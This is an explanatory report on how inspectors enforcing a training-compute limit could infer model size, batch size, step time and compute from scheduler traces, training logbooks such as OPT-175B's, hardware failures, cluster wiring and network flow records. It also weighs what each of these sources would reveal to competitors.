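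Exit statuses offer clues to trouble during training. About 40% of the jobs failed, mostly early, and used about 10% of the chip time. Users cancelled about 7% of the jobs, but these used more than 60% of the chip time. According to the study, engineers often cancelled a large run to change its settings after a loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's error. They also cancelled runs that had stalled because of hardware problems or had reached the desired performance early. A large cancelled job followed by a similar one might therefore mean that engineers changed the training recipe, but the scheduler log alone can't confirm it.

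A pretraining job printed up to hundreds of megabytes of text, mostly training metrics. For two early runs, of models with 104 billion and 123 billion parameters, the researchers used this output to find the first and last training step after each restart. Dividing the elapsed time by the number of steps gives the time per step, which hints at the batch size. The output also revealed an engineering improvement between the two runs. The 104-billion-parameter run lost a lot of progress in restarts, while the later run saved checkpoints more often and lost less.

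Other changes would barely alter the scheduler log. The researchers measured the 123-billion-parameter model on 2,048 chips with two parallelism strategies. The first split each layer over 8 chips and the model into 4 pipeline stages, which implies 64 copies of the model. The second spread the parameters over groups of 64 chips and recomputed some intermediate results, and it was about 16% faster with the same batch size. The log would show both as 2,048-chip jobs, so an inspector would need step times or finer measurements to notice the switch.

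Telemetry might also have revealed that a model was a mixture of experts. One trained on 1,024 chips in Seren kept them much less busy than the dense model did, because each server had a single network card that couldn't handle the traffic between experts. The difference could be much smaller on a cluster with a better network.

### What the publishers removed

The earlier traces come from clusters that did little or no work on large language models. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (2019) describes Microsoft's Philly clusters, where the average job used 1.9 chips. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes Helios, a trace of four clusters at the Chinese company SenseTime. These clusters trained models for computer vision and reinforcement learning, and the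 average job used 3.7 chips. Alibaba's PAI trace averages 0.7 chips per job because several jobs could share a chip. In PAI, single-chip jobs used more than 68% of the chip time, compared with less than 2% at Acme.

*Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a much larger trace, covering 14 million jobs over six months on ASI, a shared Alibaba cluster with 155,410 chips.

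| Trace | Year of data | Chips | What the publisher hid or left out | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philly | 2017 | 2,490 | Job names; codes replace the names of virtual clusters | Job status, every scheduling attempt, server addresses, utilisation |
| Helios | 2020 | 6,416 | Source code, printed output, chip utilisation | Job sizes, times and statuses |
| PAI | 2020 | 6,742 | Codes replace users and job names | Times, status, and the role of each task |
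| Acme | 2023 | 4,704 | Job names, working directories, printed output, node lists; codes replace users | Job sizes, times, statuses and stages; hardware readings for each server |
| ASI | 2025 | 155,410 | Names of non-NVIDIA chips; all but two priority levels; pretraining of the largest models | Job and model types, utilisation, network topology |

The publishers seem to agree that free text is the riskiest part of a trace. Microsoft Research's *Philly Traces* describes 117,325 jobs without descriptive names, and *cluster trace gpu v2020*, the PAI release, keeps the name field but fills it with codes. They disagree about whether to link each job to its machines, which Philly does and Acme doesn't. Some universities publish far less. For example, the University of Chicago's *data access* page offers only totals, without usernames, job names, exit codes or server names.

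Shanghai AI Lab's release shows how hard it is to remove information completely. It hides job names but gives the stage of many jobs, which the researchers worked out partly from those names. It omits node lists, but the hardware files list each server's readings under its internal network address. A job on 2,048 chips would take up more than four fifths of either cluster, so an analyst could probably find its servers by looking for those that became busy when it started. The release may be incomplete, since it lists 470,497 jobs that used AI chips while the study counts 684,000.

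### Long runs and failures at Meta

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) studies 11 months of records from two Meta clusters, with about 16,000 and 8,000 A100 chips. The clusters ran 4 million jobs, which used more than 150 million chip-hours. Most jobs were small, as at Acme. Jobs on about 4,000 chips made up less than 1% of the total but used 12% of the chip resources.

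Meta's scheduler lets a job run for at most seven days, so a longer training run appears as a series of jobs. No single job could exceed the 10^25 FLOP limit, so the inspector would have to work out which jobs belong to the same run. An A100 has a peak rate of 312 teraFLOP/s in BF16, so a week-long job on all 16,000 chips of the larger cluster at 40% utilisation would perform only about 1.2 × 10^24 operations.

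When a failed hardware check ends a job, Meta's system restarts it under the same job ID. If an engineer instead submits the next part of the run as a new job, an inspector would need the user, job name or working directory to link the two jobs. These are among the fields that publishers of traces most often hide. If an operator gave inspectors a log as heavily edited as the public traces, they could find it hard to add up the jobs in a long run.

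Failures also disclose scale, because a large job usually stops when any one of its servers breaks. If all chips are equally likely to fail, the average time between failures is

$$\text{MTTF} \approx \frac{k}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of chips in the job and $k$ is the average number of chip-hours per failure. Kokolis and colleagues report that their projections of this time agreed with data for jobs of up to about 4,000 chips.

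An inspector could use the formula to estimate a chip count that the operator had removed. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 training run had 419 failures, or about one every three hours. The run used 16,384 chips, so it had about one failure per 49,000 chip-hours. If a job on equally reliable hardware failed once a day, it would therefore be using about 2,000 chips.

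The weak point in estimating a job's size from its failures is the assumption that chips are equally reliable. At Acme, chips overheated in July 2023 while training 7-billion-parameter models, and failures became much rarer after the laboratory improved the cooling. Failures can also be hard to attribute. Kokolis and colleagues note that a communication timeout may come from a network fault or from another part of the job that is still loading data. An estimate from failures could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but it would still distinguish a job on 2,000 chips from one on 16,000.

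### What language models can read in job files

The public traces leave out source code and printed output, so they can't show how much an inspector would learn from that material. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence, although they only wanted to improve scheduling. They argue that schedulers work badly because they use little more than a job's size and owner, and not the files that contain the useful information. Their system, SchedMate, uses language models to read those files.

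When a user submits a job, SchedMate gives a language model the command line, the location of the code and the number of chips requested. The model lists and opens files in the project until it has enough information to fill in a form about the job. SchedMate then searches for similar past jobs to predict how long the new one will take.

For example, the command "python -m train experiment=pile/gpt" by itself suggests a GPT-style model and a public dataset called the Pile. The completed form of the command adds 12 layers, a hidden width of 768, a batch size of 256, a learning rate of 0.001 and 80,000 training steps. The learning rate reveals the most because no one could have calculated it from compute, time or message sizes.

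Wang and colleagues tested the predictions on Mars, a trace of 500 language-model jobs from a 1,024-chip cluster. The models had 7 billion to 100 billion parameters, and all the jobs used the same code base of about 40,000 lines. SchedMate's estimate of a job's duration had an error below 100% in 85.7% of cases, compared with 27.7% for an existing method that used only limited metadata. In a test on real hardware, adding SchedMate to an existing scheduler cut the average time from submission to completion from 6.85 to 5.53 hours.

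A separate part of the system reads printed output to find the step time. It filters out irrelevant lines and passes the rest to a language model. On 1,000 synthetic logs, half of them full of irrelevant text, it succeeded 84.3% of the time, compared with 59.2% for a language model without the filter.

This kind of reading takes little compute. Wang and colleagues ran most of their tests with an open 7-billion-parameter model. With a 14-billion-parameter model, one chip processed about 480 large jobs an hour and four chips about 2,000. At the higher rate, an inspector with access to the code could process all 684,000 jobs in the Acme study in about two weeks.

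Better duration estimates don't prove that the system read every setting correctly. The form requires the model's name, the dataset and the number of steps, but the learning rate, batch size and width are optional. The Mars jobs also shared one code base, which probably made them easier to match. The results show that code and output contain a lot of usable information, but they are weaker evidence of how reliably an automated reader could reconstruct a complete recipe. A human expert with the same files could check the uncertain items.

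### What cloud providers already see

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues write that the billing and usage records cloud providers already hold are probably enough to recognise frontier training and measure its compute. A provider would currently need direct access to a customer's code and data to learn what kind of data the customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety evaluation.

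A customer that rents whole servers can run its own scheduler and keep job names from the provider, while one that submits jobs through the provider's scheduler gives the provider a record of each job. Alibaba Cloud's *alibaba lingjun dataset 2023* covers two weeks of training on a production cluster of more than 800 servers and includes a name and type for each job. Alibaba Cloud blinded the user and tenant IDs before release, so it must have held them in the original records.

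The owner of an internal cluster can see much more. Wang and colleagues state that the owners of the Microsoft, SenseTime and Acme clusters had access to the complete source code and logs of every job. ASI's tenants are 81 Alibaba departments. Users there provide the job and model types, and software on each server collects utilisation readings.

A developer that already shares these records with a provider may still have good reason to object to an inspection, because a provider under contract has different incentives from an inspector who may work for a rival state.

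### Whether anyone could identify a model

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to identify a particular job or model in any of these traces, so nobody has measured how well the codes and omissions protect their owners. The public records don't name the model directly, so to test SchedMate on jobs from Philly and Acme, Wang and colleagues had to assign a model to each job based on the number of chips it requested.

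Acme would be a reasonable place to try estimating how many tokens a model was trained on. The study gives the sizes of two models and dates their training to March and April 2023. AcmeTrace labels jobs by stage and gives their chip counts and start and end times. An analyst could look for long series of large pretraining jobs in those months and add up their chip-hours. If the right jobs are in the release, the compute formula would then give a rough number of training tokens. However, the laboratory publishes many of its models, so an attacker would have had little to gain.

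The owners of these traces all judged them safe to publish, and the traces may leave out the most sensitive work. Li and colleagues exclude the pretraining of the largest models, which typically runs on separate clusters with newer hardware. The largest generative AI job in their trace used more than 800,000 chip-hours. At the 400 teraFLOP/s per chip that Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, that job would have used about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a ninth of the 10^25 limit.

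Acme's records are closer to what an inspector would want, but are three years old. Even if all 4,704 chips had worked on a single model for the full six months at 40% utilisation, they would have performed about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the limit. The study also leaves out chips that served finished models to users, so it can't show how well an inspector could tell training from inference in a log that contains both.

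## Training logbooks

A training logbook is the engineers' diary of settings, failures, restarts and changes. It often contains the reason why a scheduler log shows a large cancelled job followed by a similar one. An inspector checking a compute limit doesn't strictly need the logbook, but might ask for it to make sense of a confusing scheduler log. The few published logbooks show how much the operator would reveal by handing one over.

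ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), a page in an online handbook by Stas Bekman and Sam Foreman, lists logbooks from six projects between 2021 and 2023. The best known covers OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model that Meta built to match OpenAI's GPT-3 and released in May 2022. Meta published the log so that other researchers could build on the work, according to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022). The model and the chips used to train it are now several generations old. A more recent account comes from AuroraGPT, a project at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, whose engineers were still reporting on their runs in August 2026.

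### What the OPT-175B log contains

Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, summarise the run and refer readers to the 114-page log for details. The information falls into three layers:

| Layer | Examples from OPT-175B | Where else an inspector could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Run data | 992 A100 chips, up to 147 teraFLOP/s per chip, at least 35 manual restarts, more than 100 servers replaced | Scheduler log, telemetry, bills |
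| Settings | AdamW optimizer, peak learning rate of 1.2 × 10^-4, 2 million tokens per batch, clipping threshold of 1.0 and later 0.3 | Code and configuration files; calculation can recover a few |
| Reasoning | Why engineers changed a setting, what they tried first, what failed | Staff and their messages |

Much of the reasoning concerns loss divergence, in which the model's error rises sharply and doesn't recover. When this happened, the engineers lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. One warning sign they noticed was a collapse of the loss scale, a multiplier that keeps very small numbers from vanishing in a 16-bit format. The other was a jump in the size of the values in the model's last layer. So they chose checkpoints where the loss scale was still at least 1 and after which the last layer's values would shrink. Early in the run they also made training more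 stable by lowering the clipping threshold, which limits how strongly one batch can change the model.

Zhang and colleagues also describe failures. They replaced AdamW with a simpler optimizer, but progress stalled and they switched back. Resetting the loss scale fixed some divergences but not others. They left out parts of the Pile, a public dataset, partly because those parts had caused trouble in a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

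*Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022), the unofficial minutes of a workshop where Susan Zhang spoke, covers the period before the main run. Meta gave five engineers about 1,000 chips for three months. They spent the first month on about ten false starts and found a bug in their tensor-parallel code. According to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes that quotes from the log, the bug had made some of the early tuning runs worthless. The eleventh run was the first full attempt, and the engineers abandoned it for a twelfth.

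### Which layer would save a competitor the most work

For a competitor with similar hardware and a similar model in mind, the most valuable part of a logbook is probably the reasoning. OPT-175B is evidence for this, because Zhang and colleagues largely followed the published GPT-3 settings and still needed a month of false starts and then repeated repairs during the main run. The engineers wrote in the log that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour. If that figure covers the whole cluster, the month of false starts cost up to $1.8 million in chip time. A competitor who knew which attempts had failed could have skipped some of them.

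The learning-rate changes also show why settings can be of little use without the reasons for them. Zhang and colleagues publish the whole curve, including the mid-run changes, but they made each change in response to trouble in that run. A competitor who copied the curve would lower the rate at arbitrary moments. The rule for choosing a restart point would be more useful.

Some settings are valuable on their own. Before training BLOOM, a public model with 176 billion parameters, the BigScience collaboration experimented with a 104-billion-parameter model that kept diverging. *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, another page of Bekman and Foreman's handbook, traces the problem to the spread of the model's random initial weights. The software's default of 0.02 was far too large, and the team couldn't get beyond the first few thousand steps until it discovered this.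 (Meta used 0.006 for OPT-175B.) Knowing the right value would have saved the team weeks of work or more. But that value depends on the model's width, so a competitor building a model of another size would also need the explanation.

Later teams' experience supports a weaker version of the argument. The handbook recommends logbooks for choosing hyperparameters as well as for dealing with instability, which implies that the settings are valuable as well as the reasoning. But remedies don't always carry over from one model to another. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes a team that knew about the narrower starting values used in earlier models but found that they didn't help. The team stabilised training by changing the order of operations in each layer and one of the optimizer's settings.

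A remedy in a log may also rest on a wrong diagnosis. At the workshop Teague attended, Google's engineers said that loss spikes in their PaLM model seemed to come from particular batches, so they restarted training before those batches and skipped them. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tested batch skipping and found that it only postponed the spikes, which suggests that the model and optimizer were already unstable. The study used small models and a particular kind of spike, so it doesn't prove Google wrong, but it shows that a competitor who copied the remedy could waste time.

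In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (2026), Foreman says the lessons from AuroraGPT that should apply elsewhere are mostly procedures, such as testing every software update against a known result and keeping spare servers ready. Each team still has to work out other things, including optimizer stability, for its own configuration. With an 80-billion-parameter model, three optimizers failed within 14 steps, and the one that had looked safest in short tests failed first. One of these attempts used about 6,100 node-hours. Foreman cites the OPT-175B, BLOOM and GLM-130B records (the last from a Chinese university team) mainly as evidence that large runs often fail, which a competitor could learn without access to any secrets.

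The reasoning also loses value as developers turn it into software. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), about a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, describes a system that skips the update when the loss spikes and returns the data to a later batch. If the spike continues, the system lowers the learning rate. A competitor could now read in a paper roughly what Meta's engineers had to work out from day to day. The most valuable entries in a current log would be about problems with no published solution.

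Those problems may not show in a developer's published results. *K2-Horizon* (2026) counts 376 loss spikes in a run of a 375-billion-parameter model, with 222 on branches that engineers discarded and the rest in the steps that led to the finished model. Someone who saw only the final curve would miss most of these spikes, while the full log would show where they happened and what the engineers tried.

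### Compute and downtime

The OPT-175B records also show how wrong an inspector could be with only the start and end dates. The run's planned length was 300 billion tokens. With recomputation, and so eight operations per parameter and token, the training would take

$$\frac{8 \times 175 \times 10^9 \times 300 \times 10^9}{992 \times 147 \times 10^{12}} \approx 2.9 \times 10^6 \text{ seconds} \approx 33 \text{ days}$$

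Without recomputation, the answer is 25 days. The team estimated 33 days, according to Teague's minutes, so the rate of 147 teraFLOP/s probably includes recomputation.

The run took about two months. An inspector who assumed that all the chips worked at the full rate for 60 days would calculate 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP, 80% more than the 4.2 × 10^23 the planned training needed. The same mistake would give 540 billion tokens instead of 300 billion.

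If a restart record includes times, an inspector can correct this by adding up the periods between each start and the next stop, which gives the time the chips were active. The number of restarts alone is not enough. Zhang and colleagues estimate that there were more than 70 automatic restarts besides the 35 manual ones. If all these restarts together accounted for the 27 missing days, each would have taken about six hours, a figure an inspector could hardly have guessed. Some of the lost time must also have been due to loss divergences.

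The active time still includes steps that the engineers later discarded. These steps count towards a compute limit because the chips did the work, but they added nothing to the finished model. To estimate how many tokens the finished model was trained on, an inspector would have to compare the step numbers before each stop and after each restart, then subtract the repeated steps. A competitor would want that estimate, but an inspector doesn't need it to enforce a compute limit, so the operator could supply the times without the step numbers.

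Even an exact count of the tokens processed in training would not reveal the size of the dataset. The OPT-175B team had about 180 billion tokens of text, so a run of 300 billion would repeat much of it.

BLOOM shows that inspectors can't rely on a standard discount for downtime. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* reports that the model trained on 350 billion tokens, using 384 A100 chips for three and a half months. If BLOOM used recomputation and ran at the same 147 teraFLOP/s, an estimate from the dates alone would overstate its compute by only about 5%. An inspector who applied the OPT-175B discount to BLOOM would miss more than 40% of its compute.

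Spare chips cause a smaller error. BigScience (2022) announced that BLOOM was training on 416 chips, but Hugging Face counts 384. Meta's team had 1,024 chips but trained OPT-175B on 992. The extra chips in both cases were probably spares for replacing broken servers. If the scheduler log lists the whole allocation, it overstates the number of chips used for training by 8% for BLOOM and 3% for OPT-175B.

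### What is left without the settings

If Meta had deleted every explicit setting and explanation from the OPT-175B log and kept only timestamps, step numbers, restarts and speeds, some entries quoted in the course notes would have survived, such as "Node failure at ~1950 steps" and "Node down - requeue for 12.52a".

The speeds could reveal the model's size. Engineers often record speed in both operations per second and tokens per second. At the stated rate, with 175 billion parameters and eight operations per parameter per token, the OPT-175B cluster would process about 104,000 tokens per second. An inspector with both speeds could divide operations per second by tokens per second, and then by eight, to recover the 175 billion. Someone who didn't know about the recomputation would divide by six instead of eight and get 233 billion.

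The inspector could then work out the batch size from the timestamps and step numbers. If each step takes about 19 seconds at 104,000 tokens per second, a batch is about 2 million tokens. With the last step number, they could also work out the length of the run.

A progress report that lists training steps and tokens can reveal the batch size even if it leaves that figure out. Foreman's status table for AuroraGPT lists steps and tokens for each run but not the batch size. The completed 2-billion-parameter run took 92,859 steps to process 4.674 trillion tokens, or 50.3 million tokens per step. That is almost exactly 6,144 sequences of 8,192 tokens, and Foreman mentions a batch of 6,144 elsewhere in the talk. The same division gives batches of about 101 million tokens for one of the two 20-billion-parameter runs and about 25 million for the other.

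Software that restarts jobs automatically keeps more precise records than a diary. In May 2026 an AuroraGPT job stopped responding after step 37. The recovery software waited 30 minutes, replaced a server and launched the job again at 21:36:45. By 21:57:49 the job had reached step 296. It can't have resumed later than step 37, so steps took less than five seconds on average.

The pattern of restarts would also show when training had become unstable. Meta's team continued from the last saved checkpoint after a hardware failure but went back to an earlier one after the loss diverged. A large drop in the step number therefore suggests instability, although this test would miss many cases in other runs. In *K2-Horizon*, the standard response to a spike was to restart from the latest checkpoint, and engineers went further back only 40 times. During one difficult stretch, they restarted from the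 same checkpoint more than forty times before trying an earlier one. An inspector could recognise instability from that repetition alone.

Labels and prices reveal smaller details. The label "12.52a" suggests that the twelfth run had gone through dozens of versions. The idle cost works out to about $2.50 per chip-hour, a price Meta's cloud provider might not have wanted its other customers to know.

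Deleting the settings from a training logbook would protect much of the training recipe, including the learning rate, clipping threshold, optimizer and data mix. About these settings, even a careful reader would learn only that the engineers had probably changed something after a rollback. The deletion would not hide the model's size, the batch size or the number of tokens.

### What a loss curve adds

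Logs and monitoring screens often include a loss curve, which plots the model's error during training. This curve can reveal some of what the edited log hides. Zhang and colleagues write that their learning-rate changes had clear effects on the model's error on text held back from training. A reader of that curve could tell when many of the changes were made, but would have to guess their size.

A loss curve can also reveal changes in the training data. The longest AuroraGPT run used three data mixes, and its loss dropped visibly each time the mix changed, after about 4.67 trillion and 7.06 trillion tokens. The curve shows how long each stage lasted and suggests how much each change improved the loss. It doesn't show what was in the data, and part of each drop may have occurred only because the new text was easier to predict.

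Spikes are harder to interpret. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that they were concentrated in the first 40% of its training run. A competitor could learn from this when to expect trouble, but not how to prevent it. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, the handbook's collection of such curves, warns that its explanations are more often educated guesses than real ones, even though the people who wrote them had far more context than an inspector looking at a plot would have.

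A curve may also show early whether a method will succeed. Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, trained 23,788 small image-recognition models with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. Their "telemetry" comes from the training software and includes the loss, the accuracy and measures of the gradients and weights. They predicted the final accuracy of held-out models from four settings and the telemetry of the first five of 15 passes through the data. The predictions explained 92% to 99% of the variation in final accuracy, depending on the type of model and dataset. For one combination of model type and dataset, the first pass alone was almost as informative.

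A competitor trying to learn an operator's methods would want to infer the settings from the curve. Naik and colleagues didn't attempt this, and their results are mixed evidence on whether it would work. For one type of model, adding the four settings to the loss and accuracy curves cut the average error from about 7.5 to 4.0 percentage points, so the settings held much information that the curves alone lacked. Once the predictor also had detailed summaries of the curves, gradients and weights, the learning rate and batch size mattered little. Naik and colleagues think this is because the summaries already reflected them. If they are right, a detailed training record could reveal settings that the operator had removed, provided the competitor had many comparable runs to learn from.

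It is unclear how far this applies to large language models, which developers usually train once, at great expense, and with a learning rate that changes on a schedule. The study used short runs and didn't vary the schedule. Its predictor's errors were also about eight times larger when it was applied to a different image dataset with the same type of model, although it still ranked the runs fairly well. A competitor who calibrated such a tool on its own small models might therefore tell that an operator's run was going well long before it could identify the settings responsible.

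## Cluster layout and network traffic

An inspector can learn things from a cluster's wiring and network traffic that scheduler logs and logbooks don't record. The wiring stays the same from job to job, and an inspector can see it on a walk-through or in a wiring diagram. The traffic depends on the job, so it reveals much more about how the operator trains.

### What the wiring suggests

The fastest links in a cluster, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, join a small group of chips, often the eight in one server, into a high-speed domain. Slower links join the servers in a rack, then the racks, and in the largest clusters whole buildings. Si and colleagues report that in Meta's network for more than 100,000 chips, compared with the delay between chips in the same rack, the delay is 7 times as long between racks, 15 times as long between zones of a building, and 30 times as long between buildings.

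Engineers fit the parallelism strategy to these layers. At Meta, tensor parallelism stays on the fastest links, expert and pipeline parallelism come next, and data parallelism covers the longest distances because most of its exchanges can run while the chips are calculating. An inspector could use this convention to guess from a wiring diagram which kind of parallelism runs where, but a rival would gain little because the convention is public.

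The size of the high-speed domain limits tensor parallelism. In the Llama calculation, 8 was the only sensible degree of tensor parallelism because each server had eight chips. NVIDIA also sells systems with 72 chips in one domain, which give the operator more choices, so an inspector can infer less from the domain size. These systems also keep more traffic off the outer network, where recording it is easiest.

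The links between racks and buildings suggest how large a single job can be. Operators often give a group of racks less outgoing capacity than its chips could use, which network engineers call oversubscription. Meta's Llama 3 network had an oversubscription ratio of 1:7 between zones. Meta improved this to 1:2.8 in its newer network and used the same ratio between buildings, which suggests that it planned to train single models across them. An inspector enforcing a compute limit would want to know about such a plan. Weak links are harder to interpret because, as *MonkeyTree* (Zabreyko, Wang and Ghobadi, 2026) points out, operators traditionally oversubscribe their networks to save money. The ratio may therefore reflect a budget more than a training plan.

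Storage is even more ambiguous. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) explains how a Japanese cloud company sized a cluster of 800 H100 chips to continue training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 300 billion tokens within four months. The company expected two or three large jobs at once, each writing checkpoints of several terabytes every hour, while other servers generated data. It estimated one petabyte of output and doubled that for safety.

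An inspector could not have worked back from this hardware to the target. At six operations per parameter per token, the target needs about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. At the 400 teraFLOP/s per chip that Meta achieved, 800 chips would finish in less than five days and could do about 26 times that much computation in four months. The company wanted spare capacity for repeated and overlapping runs, and a wiring diagram doesn't show how much capacity is spare. The two petabytes of storage are also far more than the training text needs, since 300 billion tokens take up roughly one terabyte. The rest could be for checkpoints, generated data or video.

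The company then used the cluster for many kinds of work, including scientific-computing benchmarks, a GPT-3 training benchmark, and a months-long project to adapt two existing models of about 70 billion parameters to Japanese medicine. During that project, use shifted from large training jobs to medium-sized ones while the wiring stayed the same. An observer can learn little from a general-purpose layout like this one beyond how large the operator's ambitions are.

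A layout built for one method would disclose more. *MixNet* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a network for mixture-of-experts models in which optical switches rewire the connections within a region during training. An inspector who saw such switches would know what kind of model the operator trains, and the size of a region would suggest how many chips share the experts of one layer. However, Liao and colleagues built only a 32-chip prototype. *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026) argues that the needs of these models have also shaped the networks in today's large standard systems. An operator may therefore have such a network only because it bought a standard system.

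### The traffic of each form of parallelism

The table combines the patterns that Liao and colleagues describe with context parallelism, which Karfakis and colleagues include in their simulator.

| Parallelism | Which chips exchange data | When | Amount and pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Chips that share a layer, usually in one server | Repeatedly within each layer | The largest volume, and the same in every step |
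| Data | Chips that hold the same part of different copies of the model | Mostly at the end of each step | Bursts that grow with the model's size, often passed around a ring |
| Pipeline | Chips in neighbouring stages | For every micro-batch, in both directions | Transfers of equal size between fixed pairs |
| Context | Chips that hold different parts of the same sequences | Before attention in each layer | Grows with the number of tokens |
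| Expert | Chips that hold different experts of the same layer | Four times per layer, twice in each direction | Large, uneven and changing exchanges within a group |

Expert parallelism is the easiest kind of parallelism to recognise when its traffic crosses the network. Tokens travel to their experts and the results travel back, so every chip in the group may send data to every other, a pattern called all-to-all. Liao and colleagues measured this traffic while training Mixtral 8×7B, an open mixture-of-experts model, on 128 chips in a production data centre. The exchanges took between 33% and 55% of the training step time. The amount of data each expert received changed from step to step because it depended on the text.

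These exchanges can reveal the number of layers. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) counts two per mixture-of-experts layer in each forward pass. Mixtral has 32 such layers, which Liao and colleagues divided into four pipeline stages, so each stage performed 16 exchanges per micro-batch in the forward pass. An observer who counted these exchanges and knew the number of stages could calculate that the model has 32 layers.

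The volume of an exchange may also reveal how many experts each token uses. A chip sends a token's hidden values once to each chosen expert, so the volume per token is roughly the number of chosen experts times the hidden width times the bytes per value. An inspector who already knew the width could solve for the number of experts per token, which would help to estimate the active parameters. The estimate would be rough, because tokens whose expert is on the same chip never cross the network. *RailWave* (2026) explains that the volume between any two servers depends on both the router's choices and where the operator placed the experts.

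An operator can also change the traffic pattern. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes a method in which each server collects all the group's data, discards what its own experts don't need, and then performs the all-to-all exchange internally. The developers used it to speed up training, which became about 15% faster with groups of 16. But the method also removes the all-to-all pattern from the network between servers, so an inspector who looked for it there might wrongly conclude that the model was dense.

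Regular gradient exchanges are better evidence of training than all-to-all exchanges, because a trained mixture-of-experts model also needs all-to-all exchanges to answer users. Si and colleagues put the all-to-all exchanges during inference at a few megabytes each.

### How much data each form sends

Zabreyko and colleagues give the traffic of one training step for two dense models on 128 chips, with four copies of the model and four pipeline stages:

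| Traffic per step | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism (inside servers) | 35.8 TB | 68.8 TB |
| Data parallelism | 840 GB | 2.1 TB |
| Pipeline parallelism | 48 GB | 72 GB |

Data-parallel traffic is about 29 times pipeline traffic for GPT-3 and 17.5 times for Llama. (The paper's text gives 7.5 for Llama, which doesn't match its own table.)

As in the Llama calculation, the gradient traffic gives away the size of the model, this time from the total for the whole job. When $d$ copies of a model combine their gradients around a ring, that total is

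$$V = 2 \times (d - 1) \times N \times q$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $q$ the number of bytes per gradient. With four copies and two bytes, 70 billion parameters give exactly 840 gigabytes and 175 billion give exactly 2.1 terabytes. An inspector could therefore divide the traffic by 12 to get the number of parameters. The perfect match suggests that Zabreyko and colleagues calculated these volumes, and real readings would include retransmissions and other traffic.

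Data-parallel traffic isn't always the largest flow. When Konishi and colleagues profiled one chip in a GPT-3 benchmark on 256 chips, pipeline transfers took 91% of the time spent on communication operations and data-parallel exchanges took 4%. Some of that time may have been spent waiting, but pipeline transfers probably also moved more data. The benchmark used 16 pipeline stages and gave each stage six separate pieces of the model, so each micro-batch moved between stages 95 times in each direction instead of three. If the sequences had the benchmark's usual 2,048 tokens, pipeline traffic would come to nearly 10 terabytes per step and gradient traffic to about 2. An inspector who assumed that the larger flow was gradients would get both the strategy and the model's size wrong.

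How much traffic data reveals also depends on the kind of record. The switches in this cluster counted all the bytes that passed through them, so Konishi and colleagues could not attribute the totals to individual jobs. Each reading from the servers' network cards covered about 60 seconds, which smoothed out the bursts within a step and would hide a six-second step like Llama's. The readings would still show the total number of bytes, so someone who learned the step time from another record could calculate the traffic per step.

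### Rebuilding a training step from flow records

Flow records reveal more than byte counts because they include endpoints. In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) used them to monitor a Huawei Cloud platform where customers rent chips for training. The customers keep their machine counts and parallelism strategies private, which makes it hard for the platform's engineers to find out why a job is slow. Jiang and colleagues set out to recover some of this information without the customers' help.

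Network switches on such platforms can copy parts of passing packets to a monitoring server. Each resulting record gives a flow's start time, duration, size, source and destination, and the switches it passed through. LLMPrism uses these records and does not need the contents of the messages.

LLMPrism first groups chips into jobs. Chips in different jobs don't need to exchange data, so it puts any two chips that do into the same cluster. This leaves several clusters per job, because tensor-parallel traffic stays inside the servers and the switches don't record it. LLMPrism therefore merges clusters that occupy exactly the same servers. From one minute of records on 2,880 chips, it found 19 jobs, which the researchers confirmed with the internal teams that ran them. The method would miss a job that runs inside a single server, because the job would produce no flows to detect, and it would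 count two jobs spread over the same set of servers as one.

LLMPrism then labels each pair of communicating chips as data-parallel or pipeline-parallel:

1. It measures the gaps between successive flows. Gaps within a training step are much shorter than gaps between steps, so a statistical test for sudden changes can find where each step begins.
2. It counts how many different flow sizes occur in each step. Pipeline transfers all have the same size, while a gradient exchange usually splits into flows of several sizes. If the most common count is one, the pair gets the pipeline label.
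3. It corrects errors by using the structure of data parallelism. If chip A shares gradients with chip B, and B with chip C, then all three belong to the same group. LLMPrism relabels any supposed pipeline pair inside such a group.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on five 1,024-chip jobs whose settings they knew. The jobs trained various models, including some from the Llama family. Without the correction, LLMPrism labelled 96.00% of pairs correctly from one minute of records and 99.61% from ten minutes. With the correction, accuracy was 100% even from one minute of records.

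Finally, LLMPrism builds a timeline for each chip, placing every data-parallel and pipeline transfer on it and treating the gaps as computation. Each training step ends with a gradient exchange, so the end of that burst of traffic marks the end of the step. On a separate 1,024-chip job, the reconstructed timeline differed from the job's own profiling records by no more than 0.3%. An inspector with one minute of flow records could therefore determine the step time very precisely.

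LLMPrism did not recover model size, batch size, learning rate or any other hyperparameter. It doesn't observe tensor parallelism. It also has no label for expert parallelism, so it might well mislabel an uneven exchange between experts as a gradient exchange. The test covered only five jobs, all from teams inside the organisation that ran the platform.

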